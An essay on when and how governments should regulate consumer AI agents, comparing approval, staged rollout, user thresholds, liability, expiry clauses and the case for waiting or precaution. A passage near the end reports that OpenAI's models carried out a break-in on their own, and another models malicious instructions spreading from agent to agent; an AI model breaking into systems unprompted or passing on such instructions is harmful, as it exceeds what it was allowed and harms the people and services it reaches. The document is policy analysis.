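Registration requires much less of a company than approval does. The company tells the government who it is, what its agent can do and whom to contact when something goes wrong, and may then launch the agent.

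To approve agents, a government needs a test that separates acceptable ones from dangerous ones, and no agreed standard exists yet. It also needs a statute, staff who understand the systems, and a way to keep out products that skip the process, probably through app stores and payment companies. Registration only requires it to define which products must register.

A mistaken refusal costs 4 a year in the example and, as with Diem, is hard to notice. A mistaken approval does further damage if users treat it as a guarantee and stop checking what the agent does. Requiring approval also favours companies that can afford the paperwork.

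Updates create a further problem because an agent's maker may replace the model behind it every few months, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem in medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes, including the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without applying again.

A government could require companies to register any agent they offer to the public, and require approval only for a few functions, such as borrowing money or making payments without confirmation. Britain's financial regulator already licenses companies for some of these. Hobbyists could still run their own copies of open-source agents without telling anyone, but companies that host such agents for customers could register.

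### Staged rollout

A staged rollout lets a product start small and expand if the results are good. The government doesn't have to know at the start whether an agent is safe, but it does have to decide then what to measure and which results would justify the next stage. If it decides later, the company will already have customers waiting and will press for expansion whatever the results. The government also needs prompt access to the data, and either legal power over the rollout or the company's agreement.

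Larger stages can reveal rarer faults. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000 users, but will almost certainly appear among a million. Early volunteers tend to be better with computers than later users, so a good trial also recruits people who would not have volunteered.

If the agent is safe, limiting it to a tenth of the public costs 3.6 in the first year. The government can reduce this cost by limiting what the agent does instead of who may use it. Everyone could begin with an agent that reads a calendar and drafts replies. The next version could send messages with the user's approval, and a later one could spend up to £50 without asking. Each step would depend on how often the previous version made serious mistakes.

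Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar division by industry, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, while the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation whenever companies bear only part of the damage they cause. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a related result for research, combining a fixed tax on risky experiments with a firm limit on their scale. They compare this policy to the sandboxes that regulators run for financial technology.

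If nobody evaluates a pilot, it only delays the decision. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models companies choosing between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting, and finds that a pilot beats waiting only when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. The model omits harm to outsiders, which is a government's main concern, but the same test applies to a public pilot. A government should be able to say which decision the results could change.

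### Duties that begin at a certain size

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on services that reach a threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service. A threshold spares small companies the expense, and legislators don't have to guess which products will succeed.

A government that ties duties to a user threshold needs a reliable count of users and the legal right to demand one. It also has to pass the law before products reach the threshold. Duties arrive after a product is entrenched if the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low burdens companies that may never matter, and some may stop growing just below it. A threshold also misses small products that do serious harm, such as an agent that a criminal group offers to a few thousand people.

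Consumer agents can grow quickly enough to make the delay before duties begin a problem. Muse reached almost 4% of adults in the United States and Canada in two months. At that pace, it would reach a tenth of them in about five months. If four months' notice were given at that point, duties would begin in the ninth month at the earliest.

The number of people who have given an agent access to their email or bank account would be a better trigger than the number of users. A government could set thresholds at which a company's duties increase. At 100,000 people, the company might have to report serious failures, at a million it might need an outside audit, and at ten million it might have to let users move their instructions and records to a competitor. These numbers are illustrative, but starting with lighter duties would give officials information before they had to consider heavier ones.

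### Public requirements while standards form

A government can state what a technical standard must achieve and let engineers decide how. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Its laws set essential requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a small child, and standards bodies work out the technical details. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to have met the requirement.

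Officials need to know what the public will want from any protocol, but they don't need to predict which one will win. For personal agents, they could require that a user be able to cancel an agent's authority everywhere at once. They could also require a record of the user's instruction, the options the agent considered and what it did. Arthur's model of competing standards suggests that officials should set such requirements before one protocol gets too far ahead.

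The government also needs technically skilled people to take part while companies are writing the standard. It has some bargaining power because it owns important websites. For example, it could refuse to let agents file tax returns unless they keep the required records. If companies ignore such incentives, the government needs a law.

Mistakes at this level are serious because they spread to everything people build on the standard. In 1994 the United States required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could tap calls with a court order. Thirty years later, hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese government broke into systems that carriers used for those wiretaps. A complete record of what an agent has read and bought would also attract thieves, so a record-keeping requirement should also limit what the company stores and for how long.

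### Laws kept ready for an incident

Politicians who act only after an incident have little time to draft a law. Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016. Many of the powers in that draft were also useful against the coronavirus.

To prepare in this way, a government needs to know roughly what kinds of incident could happen, but not when or whether they will. It can keep a draft bill in reserve, which would still need a parliamentary majority when the time came to pass it. Or it can pass the law in advance with a trigger that lets a regulator act as soon as set conditions are met. The trigger has to be specific, because a vague one would let officials act against any product they disliked.

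A law for personal agents could let a regulator suspend one function, such as payments, for 14 days after evidence of widespread theft. The company would have to preserve its records and warn its users. Suspending one function would do less harm than shutting down the whole agent, which some people may rely on to order medicine or pay rent. Suspension would work well for an agent like Muse, which its maker runs centrally, but poorly for private copies of OpenClaw.

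In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill followed a break-in that OpenAI's models carried out on their own, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

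A government that prepares only for incidents will do nothing about harms that build up slowly. An agent that steers every user towards slightly worse deals may cost the public more than a dramatic theft without causing alarming headlines.

### Liability, interoperability and break-up

Once people depend on a product, a government can make the company behind it pay for harm, force the company to work with competitors, or break it up. By then officials have the most evidence, but they also face the strongest opposition.

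Liability also influences companies before any harm occurs, if they expect to pay. But the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that it can fail to deter them when a company can't afford to cover the damage or victims can't prove who caused it. Both problems apply to agents, the first especially when the company is small and the second especially when several agents are involved. A law could require the maker to refund any purchase it can't show the user approved. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records, even without detailed rules for record-keeping.

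Britain has used a similar idea against bank fraud since October 2024. Banks must refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives both banks a reason to stop the payment.

Badly designed liability can discourage useful products. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed suppliers might face wider liability. For agents, a refund limit would make the risk easier to insure, but some victims would not recover all their losses.

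Interoperability makes it easier for users to leave. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required WhatsApp to let other messaging services connect to it if they ask. Meta announced the first two connections, both with small apps, in November 2025. An equivalent rule for agents would let users take their preferences, standing instructions and permissions to a competitor. Officials would need to know exactly which technical features keep users from switching, and a mistake could expose private data to a careless company.

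Of the options, a break-up requires the most power. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982, and the company was split up in 1984. The court's ruling on Facebook and Instagram shows how a market can change before such a case ends. A court might separate an AI agent from the messaging app that brings it customers. If that were a mistake, reuniting the companies would be slow and costly.

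All these remedies work better if users can switch to a different kind of agent, so Gans recommends public funding for alternative AI designs. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because early choices that served military needs shaped civilian reactors and gave safer designs less chance to develop. A government that wants to be able to restrict one kind of agent later therefore has to make sure now that alternatives will be available.

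*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the three main AI bills in Congress fall at different points in this sequence. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act would allow emergency stop orders and limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluations without binding federal safety standards. All three bills concern the most advanced models, so they would affect a personal agent mainly through the model it runs on.

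### Review and expiry clauses

Lawmakers can add a review or expiry clause to any of these options. A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a set date, and an expiry clause ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it. Britain's Coronavirus Act had both. Members of Parliament voted on its temporary powers every six months, and most of those powers were due to expire after two years.

An expiry clause forces lawmakers to decide but doesn't ensure they learn anything first. In the two-year example, suppose lawmakers learn nothing from a ban that expires after a year. The public loses 4 during the ban and then faces an expected loss of 5 from full release. The total expected loss of 9 is worse than that from keeping the ban for both years, and much worse than that from releasing the agent at the start.

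Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a related problem for the most advanced AI. A regulator may want to promise limits on both danger and delay, but it can keep both promises only if safety research progresses quickly enough. In Gan's main scenario, the research has to be at least 57% as productive as the model's central estimate. That estimate comes from forecasters' judgments, since nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. A regulator of consumer agents has a smaller version of the same problem if it sets an expiry date without knowing how long the evaluation will take.

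Expiry dates also don't guarantee that temporary powers end. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. By then, agencies had built their work around the powers, much as businesses do with a product.

A useful clause would specify the evidence the review must consider. For a limit on spending without approval, this could include the number of disputed purchases, the money customers lost and the number of people who reached the limit. An agency other than the one enforcing the rule could do the analysis. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) found that major AI laws and frameworks provide for changes but don't specify what information should prompt them. Kolt and colleagues think this has advantages,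 because nobody can list every surprise in advance. A clause can still require particular figures and leave lawmakers free to consider others.

### The case for waiting

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known argument for letting new products proceed. He thinks people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies without official permission, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will result. If problems appear, he thinks society can deal with them through education, competition, lawsuits and targeted rules. He warns that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent many of the best outcomes from happening.

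The two-year example gives this view some support. The agent is safe nine times out of ten, and if the release can be undone with little loss, full release is clearly best. The example also assumes that the government knows the probabilities and will use its powers sensibly. Real officials may exaggerate a danger because people blame them more for harms they allow than for benefits they prevent. Established companies may also encourage strict rules to keep out competitors.

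Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, by contrast expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organizations adapt more slowly than laboratories improve their models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from many sources and recover from it. This includes better computer security, incident reporting and research into how people use AI. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

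Resilience can make waiting safer. If better fraud protection and easier switching halve both the damage and the cost of undoing, the expected loss from full release in the example falls from 5.4 to 2.9, compared with about 4.3 for the small release. Gans similarly finds that a government that invests more in limiting harm has less need to learn about it first. The calculation leaves out the cost of the protection, but much of that protection would be worth having anyway, since criminals also attack people who don't use agents.

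Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes there will be time to adapt. Installing a consumer agent takes minutes, and Muse's growth shows how quickly people can adopt one, but it may take years before most people trust an agent with their money. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that require people to depend heavily on an agent than for harms that require only access to their email.

Supporters of waiting can also cite past warnings that proved wrong. In 2023, prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who support speed limits in principle, wrote in June 2026 that this call seemed premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. But by late July, members of Congress were citing the break-in by OpenAI's models as a reason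 for emergency powers.

### The precautionary reply

The precautionary principle allows governments to restrict an activity before they have conclusive evidence of harm, and often requires those who want to pursue it to show it is safe. Critics object that almost anything might be dangerous, so the principle could block nearly every new technology. Kolt and colleagues accept that this objection has merit and propose a narrower version for harms that spread quickly through connected systems.

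Kolt and colleagues compare such harms to an epidemic. Closing a border can be most useful when only a few people are ill, which is also when officials know least about the disease. Once the infection is everywhere, officials know much more, but closing the border achieves little. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. In these cases, Kolt and colleagues want governments to act on interim results, for example by requiring extra safeguards when early tests reveal a dangerous ability.

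They argue that the cost of a precaution usually grows steadily, while the harm from delay can grow exponentially. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million a day. Officials who wait ten days for better evidence save £10 million. But if each compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to one other agent every day, the number of compromised agents doubles daily, and a problem that affects 100 people at the start affects 102,400 by the end.

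That calculation assumes that the danger is real and that the precaution would stop it. If every early warning led to a restriction, the harm from false alarms would add up too. Kolt and colleagues therefore think the decision should depend largely on how closely AI systems are connected to each other and to services such as power or finance.

Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, makes a more political case for early action in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress failed on social media and is still failing. That is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers will act promptly once they have evidence, but it doesn't help them decide which rule to pass.

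When a government should act on personal agents depends on how quickly the harm spreads and how easily it can be repaired. Wrong hotel bookings happen one at a time, and a refund repairs most of the damage, so a government can wait for complaints and see which mistakes are common. But a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent could reach thousands of people before anyone complains. A government could sensibly leave bookings to consumer law and require every large operator to show, before launch, that within minutes it can stop its agents from exchanging messages.
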